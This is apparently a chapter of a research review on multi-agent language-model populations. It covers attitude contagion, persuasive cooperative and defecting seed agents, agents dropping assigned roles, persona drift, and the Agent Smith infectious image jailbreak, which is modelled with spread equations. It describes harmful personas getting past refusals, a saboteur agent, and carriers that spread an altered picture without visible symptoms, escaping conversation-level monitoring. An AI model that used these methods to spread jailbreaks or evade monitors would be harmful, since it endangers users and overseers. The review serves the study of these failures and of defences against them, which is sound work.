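The main recent experiment also relies on questionnaires. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents built on the same language model play five-round games of conflict and cooperation, including the prisoner's dilemma. In some games, all three had a default persona, a competitive player who follows the rules. In others, one had the default persona, one was benevolent, and one was malicious and told to win even by deceit. Before and after each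 game, the default player answered yes-or-no questions about its attitudes.

The table gives the change in its agreement with Machiavellian statements, in percentage points. In the last two columns, the players were mixed and the agents also received a reminder before every turn.

| Model | All default | Mixed players | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, instructions and own traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
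| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 36 | 45 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 25 | 38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | 7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On DeepSeek-V3.2, competition alone shifted the default player's answers, and adding a malicious and a benevolent player shifted them by another 11 points. On Llama 3.3, nearly all of the shift came from adding these two players. The other two models hardly reacted to them, so hostile attitudes do not spread in every population. The comparison also cannot isolate the malicious player's effect, because both players joined at the same time.

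Repeating an agent's instructions to counter drift increased it on three of the four models. Chang and colleagues argue that this happened because the instructions leave out traits the model showed before the game, such as agreeableness. Reminding the agent of statements it had agreed with earlier mostly reversed the shift. The increase may also have a simpler cause, since the default instructions open by calling the agent a competitive player and repeating them repeats the cue to compete.

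These scores measure how agents described themselves while a hostile game was still in their context. They don't show whether the agents lied or betrayed others more often. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested team performance by giving one member the worst possible answer to a survival-ranking task and telling it to sabotage the group. Team performance fell only slightly, probably because members averaged their views, which diluted the saboteur's. Averaging also kept teams from making full use of a real expert.

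### One cooperative agent among five

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Align Once* that, with the right kind of training, a lone cooperator can influence its group even if the group tends to dilute unusual views. In their game, two teams of five choose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Before each round, team members speak in turn and then decide by majority vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Some rounds count for more than others.

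The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on arguments for cooperation, including arguments for cooperating even after a betrayal. A larger model wrote these arguments as responses to teammates. The researchers then placed one agent running on the fine-tuned model, the "seed", in a team with four agents running on the original model. The team's rate of cooperation rose from 24.8% to 62.2%, averaged over scenarios not in the training data. The seed had only one of the five votes, so at least two unmodified agents had to vote with it each time the team cooperated.

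The effect varied widely between scenarios. In a separate test with five runs per scenario, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the story was about sharing computing power, but only from 32% to 36% when it was about a trade war. Training seeds on cooperation specifically also mattered. A seed fine-tuned on general reasoning instead brought the cooperation rate to 41%, and adding more such seeds did not raise it further.

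Hsing and colleagues attribute the effect to persuasion. When they muted the seed, letting it state its vote but not its reasons, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. However, muting must also have changed how the seeds voted, because the team cooperated only 50% of the time with four muted seeds, even though four votes out of five decide any majority. This change may explain some of the drop with a single seed.

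Cooperation could also hurt the team. According to an appendix, the opponent in the main experiments defected in every round. A team that cooperates against it loses 6 points instead of 3, although the two teams' combined score rises from −6 to 0. The seed was persuading its teammates to let the opponent exploit them in order to raise the combined score.

### How far the effect reached, and whether it lasted

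Seeds also influenced agents built on other models. A single Qwen seed raised cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B agents from an average of 65% to 92%. The gain was smaller and less consistent among Mistral Small 3.1 agents. Teams of 10 and 15 reached 98% to 100% cooperation with only a fifth of their members as seeds, since everyone hears every argument.

The effect was much weaker where agents met only in pairs. Hsing and colleagues placed 100 agents on a grid where they had to trade sugar and spice to survive. Trades between two neutral agents succeeded 34.8% of the time without cooperative seed agents, 30.2% when seeds made up 40% of the population, and 38.2% when they made up 50%. Seeds traded well with everyone, but neutral agents treated each other much as before until seeds were half the population, and even then the improvement appeared mainly late in the simulation.

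In the same world, fine-tuning mattered far more than the assigned persona. Two populations of 100 agents received the same persona, a self-interested exploiter, but one ran on the fine-tuned model and the other on the original. The fine-tuned agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the others, and 85% of them avoided starvation, compared with 13%.

To test whether cooperation would last without the seeds, the researchers waited until teams were cooperating steadily and then replaced the seeds with unmodified agents. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had contained one seed and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had contained three. Both rates remained well above the 24.8% baseline, but the comparison is biased in the seeds' favour because it includes only teams that had already settled into cooperation.

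It is also unclear what sustained the cooperation. The unmodified agents' weights never changed, and the software deleted each round's discussion, including the seeds' arguments, before the next round. The results of earlier play remained, and a record of cooperation may be enough to prompt more of it. Hsing and colleagues suggest that agents can also work out the reasons for cooperating again when the story provides them. Cooperation held up almost perfectly in stories about a pandemic and AI safety, and fell most in an election story and an abstract version with only payoffs. Separating these explanations would require putting agents that once had a seed teammate into a new game with no record of the old one.

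The researchers then reversed the training by fine-tuning a seed agent on arguments for defecting. When they placed it among unmodified Llama 3.1 8B agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. Harmful behaviour therefore spreads between agents in the same way as restraint. A benign item can also displace a harmful one in a chat population.

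## Agents that drop their role and copy their partner

An assigned persona can shape an agent's behaviour only while the agent keeps to it. In *CAMEL*, where agents playing a stock trader and a programmer built a trading bot together, the programmer sometimes began giving the instructions. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research studied this kind of failure in *Echoing* (2025), mostly in agents that bargain with each other. They say an agent is "echoing" when it abandons its assigned role and mirrors its conversation partner.

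### Buyers that begin to sell

In three of the four settings, a customer agent negotiates with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. In the fourth, a patient agent consults a doctor agent. Each agent has its own instructions, tools and private score to maximize, and the two exchange only messages. In the hotel setting, for example, the customer agent has a budget of $150 a night and gains a point for every dollar it saves, while the hotel agent gains from profit and from selling extras.

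The researchers paired 22 customer agents, which differed in model or reasoning effort, with three seller agents. They collected more than 2,500 conversations from the resulting 66 configurations.

In one of these, the buyer of a car ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the dealer on GPT-4o. The dealer offered a Toyota for $35,500 and asked whether the buyer would like a backup camera for another $500. The buyer replied, "I can include the backup camera for you", and put the total at $35,000. The dealer called this a great deal and went to start the paperwork. Neither agent pointed out that the buyer had made a sales offer to the dealer. The buyer's total was $1,000 below the dealer's price with the camera, so an agent that drops its role does not always get a worse deal.

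GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether either agent had echoed the other by taking on its language or point of view. It agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations. However, in another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%. Comparisons between agents are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

### How often agents echoed

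Echoing rates in the bargaining settings ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on which model played the customer. Across all settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 17% of conversations when buying supplies and 58% when buying a car. All of these models are now old. Model size did not predict the rate, since the two small Llama 3.1 models echoed less than many larger ones.

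Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that did not reason first. The rates at low, medium and high reasoning effort differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. In the reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues could inspect, models rarely checked whether a reply suited their role. Explicitly telling the customer agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success helped some models slightly, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash.

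Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. The researchers link this to the growing length of the conversation, but most deals closed within ten turns, so echoing also began near the end. In two of the published hotel examples, the customer agent drops its role while confirming the booking, and in one it tells the hotel that "we look forward to welcoming you". Closing a deal may matter as much as the number of turns before it.

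One fairly effective remedy was to require every reply to have two fields, one stating the agent's role and one containing the message, which reduced echoing to 9%. That figure is not directly comparable with the averages above because the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models and left out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed the most. Another remedy backfired. When the software added a reminder of the agent's identity to the agent's own earlier messages, agents began writing the reminder into their replies while still talking like hotel staff.

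### Three hypotheses

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) offer three hypotheses for why echoing happens. Their system generates conversations between a client, who has a persona and a problem, and a responder. In one conversation, the client says it feels overwhelmed by financial planning, and the responder suggests starting with the basics. The client then asks the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten messages later, the client is offering emotional support, and the responder thanks it.

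An agent may copy its partner because the transcript mislabels who is speaking. Chat models learn from transcripts that label each message as the user's or the assistant's, and they use these labels to determine whose words to continue. If the software gives both agents the same labelled transcript, the labels can be right for only one of them. The client may then receive the responder's advice labelled as its own and continue giving advice.

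Assistant training could also explain why the client drops its role. Developers train models to help, explain and suggest, and much less to be the person who needs help, so the client's persona prompt works against a strong habit. Every helpful message from the responder adds another example of that habit to the client's context.

Finally, the agents may reinforce each other's slips. Once the client has given advice, the responder reads it and answers as though it were normal. The client reads this answer before writing again, so each slip makes the next one more likely, until both agents sound the same.

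### Evidence for each

Luo and Laban tested the labels directly. Their software records who wrote each message and relabels the history before every call, so that each agent sees its own messages marked "self" and the other's marked "partner", with the words and their order unchanged. With ordinary labels, human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. They found none with the new labels in any of nine pairs, though an LLM judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations.

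This is strong evidence that labels mattered in their system. It doesn't rule out the other two explanations, because, as Luo and Laban point out, clear labels may also weaken the assistant habit and the feedback. Nor did relabelling fix everything. The researchers repeatedly asked the client about its values, its way of coping and its motivation, and measured how far the answers had moved from those it gave at the start:

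drift = 1 − cos(first answer, current answer),

where each answer is a list of numbers representing its meaning. Relabelling generally reduced this drift but did not remove it, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 it made no reliable difference to motivation.

Mislabelling probably doesn't explain the car buyer's echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent its own version of the history, and their published code treats messages labelled "assistant" as that agent's own, so the labels were apparently right, yet echoing was still common. The assistant habit fits better, because customers echoed more than sellers in all three bargaining settings. But a seller already talks like a helpful assistant, so a customer that copies the seller will produce much the same words as one that falls back on its training. Separating the two explanations would require a different pairing, such as two customers.

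The evidence for feedback is less direct. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 conversations became repetitive and alike within 25 turns. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) provides a better comparison. It ran ten agents on one model and assigned them firm views for or against subsidies for electric cars. When the agents answered a questionnaire for 20 rounds without hearing each other, every agent on all five models tested stayed on its assigned side. When they discussed the issue, only 60% of the claude-opus-5 agents stayed on their assigned side, while agents on gpt-4.1 and gemini-3.7-flash still held their positions.

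These roles therefore did not fade with time alone. But agents in the silent version also wrote no statements of their own, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reading a partner's messages from the effect of writing one's own. It also shows only that one agent influences another, not that their slips reinforce each other in a loop. Testing for a loop would require fixing one agent's messages in advance, so that it could not react to the other's slips.

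Agents may also drift from their persona because the model gives less weight to the opening persona prompt as the conversation grows, an explanation that Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) summarize from earlier work in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They ran 1,200 conversations in which a model, in some cases GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD. Sending the whole persona again during the conversation reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. An instruction about the particular behaviours that had slipped reduced it by 87%, but another model wrote that instruction using the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift. If the prompt's loss of weight were the only cause, sending the persona again should have reduced drift more, so there are probably other causes.

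### The default character inside a model

The assistant habit has a measurable counterpart inside some models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B through their activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They also had it answer as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

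*v* = (average activations as itself) − (average activations in other roles).

The researchers place a reply on the axis by averaging its activations into one list of numbers *h* and computing the projection onto the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩. A high value means the model is close to its default character, and a falling value over a conversation means it is drifting away. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made models readier to take on another identity. For example, a "debugger" that had called itself Qwen then claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with a decade of experience.

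With no persona assigned, the models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but only weakly predicted how far the model would move from its previous position (R² of 0.10). In a population of agents, the latest message usually comes from another agent.

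Echoing may run in the opposite direction. A customer agent starts in an assigned role, and if the assistant habit is the cause, its activations should move towards the Assistant end as it begins to sell. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not measure activations, so this prediction is untested. The three models Lu and colleagues studied were also well short of the frontier and did not use step-by-step reasoning.

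### An agent that stopped being Paul

An agent can also lose its role with no partner to copy. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. Paul ran on a version of OpenClaw, software for agents that run continuously, and scheduled messages regularly woke it to check for work. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) tested his first suspicion, that these repeated exchanges had worn the persona away, and found that they had not. With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, he saw no failures in 46 attempts, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word.

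The cause was a software fault that left the persona out of the system prompt when a session resumed, although the program had included it at the start and kept the conversation history. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, the agent failed in at least one way in 37 of 40 sessions, such as by treating the user's message as meant for someone else. It failed in none of the 20 sessions where the persona was present throughout. Fifteen scheduled messages did no more damage than one, which is evidence against a gradual build-up in this case.

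The conversation history alone was sometimes enough to keep an agent in its role. With no persona in their instructions, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else after a conversation with a person that referred to Paul often. When a single automated message replaced that conversation, agents usually did treat Paul as someone else. Putting the persona back returned the agent to the role of Paul in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five in which the agent had just treated Paul as someone else.

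The agents fell back on Claude, the default character, but this was not always visible. Some affected agents returned to normal conversation after the user contradicted them. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 of these agents answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose persona had never gone missing. (These figures use categories that Fraile Navarro refined after his raters disagreed. Under his original categories, the figures were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.) A normal-looking chat is therefore poor evidence that an agent still has its role. However, the experiments covered only one model and one software system.

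### Long sessions and a short reminder

Models can also drift from their default assistant character. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions in which people worked with coding agents. They copied the context at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, which left the original session undisturbed. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language may reply in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after hours of debugging. The researchers scored how closely each answer matched the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3, and compared it with the score after meaningless text of the same length.

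In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work. Across all sessions, the change was already present a tenth of the way in and did not keep growing. Compressing the context, which coding agents do when it gets too long, did not undo the change.

Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens returned nearly every model to its usual manner. The exchange included a reminder that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and an example of a correctly formatted answer. Several of the test questions ask about preferences, so the reminder supplies the expected answer, which weakens this result. On other formatting tasks, the exchange worked no better than a placebo with the same structure but no mention of identity. Ding and colleagues conclude that the exchange acts as a general reset.

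The size of the drift is also uncertain. Over all 57 sessions it averaged 0.165 points on Claude Sonnet 5, and five LLM judges disagreed on whether it was positive. Differences between models were more stable, and in a September 2026 extension Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. For agents with personas, the remedy also has the drawback of restoring the default assistant, which may be the character that is displacing the assigned one.

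### When losing a role helps and when it harms

If the assigned role is hostile, losing it can make an agent safer. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and it began giving unethical advice. The user then asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The model's activations returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request, about a fake passport, in half of the reruns. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), milder personas (sarcastic and cold) also moved towards each model's default manner over 100 turns.

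The default character is protective because developers trained it to be. On the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, harmful requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time when the prompt assigned a persona willing to help with them, and at most 4.5% of the time without a persona. Distance from the default does not fully explain harmful answers, since the "demon" persona gave more of them than the "angel" persona even though both lie about equally far from the default.

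The researchers also tried holding models near the default by setting a minimum τ for the projection:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

With *v* scaled to length one, this raises any reply below the minimum to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. On Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of ability. Qwen still played the broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

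An agent that drops its role does harm when the role was meant to protect someone. A buyer's agent is supposed to guard its client's budget, and the seller will not correct it if it stops. An agent assigned to object to a plan or check another agent's work could fail in the same way. None of these experiments included such an agent, but the claude-opus-5 agents' change of sides on subsidies suggests that an agent assigned to disagree can easily stop doing so. Completion rates would not reveal the problem, because agents that echoed their partners still closed their deals.

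Agents that share a backbone have a further problem, because they all have the same default to fall back on. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues measured the spread of opinions within each population. Among claude-opus-5 agents with firm views, the spread after 20 rounds was 0.41 without discussion and 0.18 with it. When the agents started with a milder mix of opinions, the spread fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without any discussion, so the model's own leaning was enough to make them agree. On gpt-4.1, agents with the same milder mix moved further apart without discussion, so a shared backbone does not always produce agreement.

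### Same model or different models

Two groups have compared pairs on the same model with pairs on different ones. Luo and Laban tested every combination of three models. With ordinary labels, human reviewers found echoing in the following percentages of conversations:

| Client's model | GPT-4o-mini responder | DeepSeek-V3.2 responder | Qwen-Plus responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 63 | 57 |
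| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 41 | 24 |
| Qwen-Plus | 9 | 33 | 19 |

Clients echoed in an average of 47% of conversations when both agents used the same model and 33% when they used different models. Each model is client and responder equally often in both averages, so the gap does not come from one model echoing more than the others. But the client's model affects echoing more than whether the two models match. GPT-4o-mini clients echoed in more than half of conversations with every partner, and Qwen-Plus clients echoed more with DeepSeek-V3.2 than with their own model. Three models are too few to establish a general rule. Correct labels removed echoing from both kinds of pair.

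Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. Two agents on the same model settled into a manner typical of that model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, often commented on the conversation itself, and Grok 4.1 stayed combative. When the researchers paired different models, each usually moved towards the other's manner. They measured this as

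contraction = 1 − (distance between the two models' final messages when paired) / (distance between their final messages when each debates itself).

The average over 17 pairs was 23.6%, so most of the difference between models remained. Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners shifted towards its habit of commenting, while GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it as the debate went on. Using different models therefore preserves some variety but doesn't stop agents from copying each other. However, Ko and Geiping measured style and stance, and two agents can come to sound alike while each still does its own job.

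## The million-agent chat simulation

When one agent echoes another, the backbone has to generate the copied behaviour again each time. The spread of a harmful item can depend less on the model if the software copies the item from one agent's memory to the next. *Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, first posted in February 2024) simulates a population that works this way and tracks a harmful picture through up to a million agents. The paper calls this an infectious jailbreak because it passes from agent to agent without further effort from the attacker. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first such attack on agents that read pictures.

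Most of the runs used LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small open model from 2023 since surpassed by newer ones, so how easily it was compromised is weak evidence about current models. The math describing the spread is more likely to apply to them, because it depends on how agents meet and what they keep in memory.

### The agents and their albums

All the agents in a run normally used the same underlying language model. Their names came from a collection of real people's names. Their species, gender, personality, hobby, birthday, catchphrase and other persona properties came from a data file on the villagers of *Animal Crossing*, a Nintendo game about a village of talking animals. The software drew each property separately, so the combinations could be odd. Arvene, for instance, is a female lion with a "big sister" personality and the catchphrase "ribbette".

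Each agent also started with an album of ten pictures of objects from the game. Arvene's included a grand piano, a claw-foot tub and a hanging terrarium.

In every round, the software shuffles the agents, makes half of them questioners and the other half answerers, and pairs them off. CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches a picture, retrieves the picture that best fits the questioner's plan. The text histories hold the last three exchanges. Only the answerer saves the picture, in place of the oldest one in its album, so pictures travel in one direction, from questioner to answerer. (The project page for *Agent Smith* has this the wrong way round, but a picture that went back into the album it came from could never spread.)

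To start an outbreak, the researchers placed an altered picture in an agent's album. CLIP nearly always selected this picture over the others, and a model shown it tended to write a particular harmful sentence.

### Carriers and infected agents

An agent with the altered picture in its album is a carrier. It counts as infected only if it also shows symptoms, meaning that it asks the harmful question or gives the harmful answer. Three rates describe the process:

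- **Transmission rate (β):** the chance that a carrier passes the picture to a clean partner when it is the questioner.
- **Recovery rate (γ):** the chance that a carrier loses the picture in one round.
- **Symptom rate (α):** the chance that a carrier shows symptoms in one round.

In the experiments, the researchers chose a harmful sentence in advance and counted an agent as infected only if it wrote that sentence word for word. The current infection rate is the share of agents that did so in a given round, and the cumulative rate is the share that had done so at least once.

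The sentences came from a standard list of 574 harmful strings. The researchers excluded 28 of them because LLaVA-1.5 7B already complied with those when they were entered as text. In most runs, the harm consisted of agents repeating one offensive or violent sentence. In another run, the target was a command in the format that agents use to call tools, and almost every agent had produced it before round 24. The tool was a placeholder that only printed a message.

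### Deriving the rate of spread

Let *c*(*t*) be the share of carriers at the start of round *t* in a population of *N* agents. Each round has *N*/2 chats. In any one of them, the chance that the questioner is a carrier and the answerer is clean is *c*(*t*)(1 − *c*(*t*)), and the picture then crosses with probability β. The expected number of new carriers is therefore

(*N*/2) · β*c*(*t*)(1 − *c*(*t*)).

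Dividing by *N* turns this number into a share of the population. Over the same round, a fraction γ of the existing carriers lose the picture. Putting the two together gives

*c*(*t*+1) = *c*(*t*) + β*c*(*t*)(1 − *c*(*t*))/2 − γ*c*(*t*).

The factor of one half appears because only agents that answer can receive a picture, and only half the agents answer in any round. The factor 1 − *c*(*t*) slows the spread as carriers increasingly meet agents that already have the picture.

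While carriers are rare, 1 − *c*(*t*) is close to 1, and their share is multiplied each round by about 1 + β/2 − γ. It grows if β/2 is larger than γ, so the threshold is β = 2γ. Above the threshold, the share settles where gains and losses balance:

β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 = γ*c*, which gives *c* = 1 − 2γ/β.

This level does not depend on how many carriers there were at the start. At or below the threshold, the share falls to zero.

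If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the long-run share of carriers is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. With 1,000 agents, that means 750 carriers. In 500 chats, a carrier questions a clean agent 18.75% of the time, or about 94 times, and the picture is passed on in 80% of those chats. This creates 75 new carriers, while 10% of the 750 existing carriers, also 75, lose the picture, so the total stays at 750. If each carrier has a 95% chance of showing symptoms, 71.25% of the population is infected.

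If the recovery rate rises to 0.4, the population is exactly at the threshold and the picture dies out slowly. If half the agents started as carriers, 2.4% would still have it after 100 rounds. At a recovery rate of 0.5, the share of carriers shrinks by at least a tenth every round.

Any defence that lowers β to 2γ or less will therefore end the outbreak, however many agents already carry the picture. Gu and colleagues left open how to build such a defence, and *Cowpox* made an early attempt.

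They also compared the equation with a simulation of 16,384 agents and found a close fit. Those agents had fixed values of α, β and γ, so the fit confirms the algebra but can't show that agents running on a language model have constant rates. The album experiments suggest that their rates vary.

### From a million agents to a billion

Because early growth is a matter of multiplication, a much larger population needs only a few more rounds. The usual way to show this is to treat time as continuous. If the outbreak starts with one agent, the number of rounds needed to reach a given share of carriers is then

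*T* = (2/(β − 2γ)) · (ln *N* + *K*),

where *K* depends on the target share and the two rates but hardly at all on *N*. With β = 1 and γ = 0, going from a million agents to a billion adds 2 ln 1000, or about 14 rounds, which is the number Gu and colleagues give.

The round-by-round equation gives about 17 rounds, because at these rates the number of carriers at first grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, and ln 1000 / ln 1.5 is 17.0. The continuous version gives faster growth, a factor of about 1.65 per round, because it lets a new carrier start passing the picture on before the round ends. The agents chat in rounds, so 17 is the better figure, though the practical conclusion is the same with either number.

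The fast spread depends on random pairing. If the agents stood in a ring and could talk only to their two neighbours, then starting from one carrier, there could be at most two new carriers per round, and reaching a million agents would take about half a million rounds. Most working multi-agent systems lie between these extremes, with fixed teams and a few agents that talk to everyone.

### How fast the picture spread

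In the largest run, with just over a million agents, nearly all were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. Two smaller runs started with the same share of carriers, one in 1,024. The current infection rate at round 22 was as follows:

| Number of agents | Infected at round 22 (%) |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 95.0 |
| 131,072 | 96.0 |
| 1,048,576 | 96.2 |

Population size made little difference when the starting share of carriers was the same, as the equation predicts. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the equation gives a share of 96.3% after 22 rounds. The picture was thus spreading at nearly the highest speed this form of chat allows. Each of these runs used only one harmful sentence because of the computing time required. Thirty-two rounds with a million agents took nearly a month on eight A100 graphics processors.

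Gu and colleagues ran most of their other tests with 256 agents. The picture also spread among agents running a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, another open model. In runs that used more strongly altered pictures, flipping, resizing or compressing them did not stop the spread, though the current infection rate fluctuated after reaching about 90%. Extending the text history from three exchanges to fifteen made little difference.

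*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) repeated the simulation with 128 agents, four of them carriers at the start. Without a defence, every agent had been infected at least once by round 24 on all four models tested, including the somewhat newer Qwen2-VL. The published results for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical in every column, so one set may be a copying error. Even the newest of the four models is small and now old.

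### Attacks that did not spread

The researchers compared the altered picture with three simpler attacks. They planted a picture with instructions written on it in one attack and a made-up exchange in an agent's text history in another, but neither infected any agents. In the third, an attacker jailbreaks one more agent by hand every round, which would reach 32 of 256 agents after 32 rounds.

The design of the agents' memories may explain why the planted text failed. The software passes the picture on unchanged but never passes on an agent's text history, so text can reach the next agent only if the model writes it out again in a question or an answer. This made the population much better suited to spreading pictures than text. The attempt also used a single template and a weak model, and the score required an exact sentence, so the failure is weak evidence about text in general. Papadopoulos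 and colleagues later found that goals and ideologies can spread between agents by persuasion in ordinary messages.

### What a smaller album changes

An agent with a short memory forgets the picture sooner. Gu and colleagues varied the size of the album and tested four versions of the picture at each size. The ranges in this table cover the four versions:

| Pictures in album | Infected at round 16 (%) | Round at which 90% were infected |
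|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44–56 | 23.0–23.8 |
| 4 | 72–80 | 18.2–19.0 |
| 6 | 86–90 | 16.2–18.0 |
| 8 | 86–90 | 16.4–18.0 |
| 10 | 78–90 | 16.6–18.4 |

These are current rates, averaged over five harmful sentences. The spread was five to seven rounds slower with albums of two than with albums of ten. The picture spread at least as well with albums of six as with albums of ten, probably because a larger album contains more clean pictures that CLIP might select instead.

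The slower spread with two-picture albums fits the equation, but the share of agents infected does not. An agent receives a new picture only when it answers, which is every other round on average. In an album of two, the altered picture leaves after two more arrivals, or about four rounds, so the recovery rate is roughly a quarter. With β = 0.8, the long-run share of carriers should then be 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5%. Even with β = 1 it should be only 50%, yet more than 90% of the agents were infected by round 24.

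The explanation is that γ is not constant. A carrier loses the altered picture only if the arrivals that push it out are clean, and clean arrivals become rare as the picture spreads. Once the population has settled, the chance that any one picture in an album is the altered one is about β*c*, since its sender must have been a carrier and CLIP must have chosen it. An agent is clean only if all *k* pictures in its album are clean, so

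*c* = 1 − (1 − β*c*)ᵏ.

For *k* = 2 and β = 0.8, this gives 94% instead of 37.5%. With ten pictures, the share is practically 100%. (The calculation assumes that an album can hold the same picture more than once, which the published procedure appears to allow.)

The threshold is unchanged because nearly all arriving pictures are clean when the altered one is rare. An early carrier with an album of *k* pictures passes the altered one on about *k*β times before losing it, so an album of two stops an outbreak only if β is below one half. Gu and colleagues note that their rates may vary from round to round and treat them as averages. As a defence, shortening agents' memories can prevent or slow an outbreak, but it does much less once most agents carry the picture.

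### Acting in character

The table compares how the picture spread when the prompts only listed an agent's properties with how it spread when they told the agent to behave as the named character. The ranges again cover four versions of the picture, and each value is an average over five harmful sentences.

| | Persona listed | Persona acted out |
|---|---|---|
| Ever infected by round 8 (%) | 23.0 | 16.7–20.9 |
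| Ever infected by round 16 (%) | 93.8 | 88.2–92.0 |
| Ever infected by round 24 (%) | 99.6 | 99.5–99.6 |
| Round at which 90% had ever been infected | 15.0 | 16.2–16.8 |
| Round at which 90% were currently infected | 16.0–16.2 | 17.4–19.0 |

Acting in character delayed the 90% mark from round 15 to about round 17, and by round 24 the difference had almost vanished.

Even this small delay is uncertain. The paper reports the acted-out condition a second time, with the same stated settings, as the baseline for the album tests. In those runs, agents reached the 90% mark between rounds 15.6 and 16.6, so the delay was between 0.6 and 1.6 rounds. The share of agents ever infected by round 16 differed by up to five percentage points between the two sets of runs, about as much as it differed between the two kinds of prompt.

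The results with listed personas also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. All four versions of the picture gave exactly the same cumulative figures, probably because every run used the same sequence of pairings and transmission almost never failed, so the pairings alone determined who was infected when. A different sequence might have reached 90% infection a round or two earlier or later. The round-by-round equation, with β = 1 and γ = 0, predicts that infection reaches 90% of 256 agents at round 17.

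The acted-out prompts differ in other ways, any of which could have delayed the 90% mark even if the character itself had no effect. They ask the agent to explain its choice of picture, and they drop an instruction to keep the question simple. As Gomes Gomes, a snooty mouse, the model picks a cushion and explains that it likes to unwind after a day as the centre of attention. Longer replies like this put different text in the agents' histories and make it harder to pass a test that accepts only one exact sentence.

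Every run gave the agents personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether a population of named characters is easier or harder to infect than a population of identical agents. Varied personas did not stop the infection from spreading, even though the researchers had not used these personas when they prepared the picture.

A music-loving lion and a lazy deer write different plans, which normally retrieve different pictures from their albums. Ma and colleagues report that infected agents with different personas still write different plans, but these plans tend to retrieve the same picture. This removes the variety in retrieval that could have slowed the picture's spread.

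### Carriers that showed no symptoms

Some outbreaks failed when agents acted out their personas and the alteration to the picture was faint. Gu and colleagues show three examples with 256 agents. Infections rose very slowly in one, dropped suddenly in another, and stayed low throughout in the third.

The picture was still spreading in all three. The researchers tracked the rates round by round and found that β stayed high while α was low, so carriers kept passing on the picture even though it did not make them write the harmful sentence. This happened because the software copied the picture regardless of what the agents wrote about it. Someone who watched only the conversations would have concluded that the outbreak was over, although the picture was in albums across the population.

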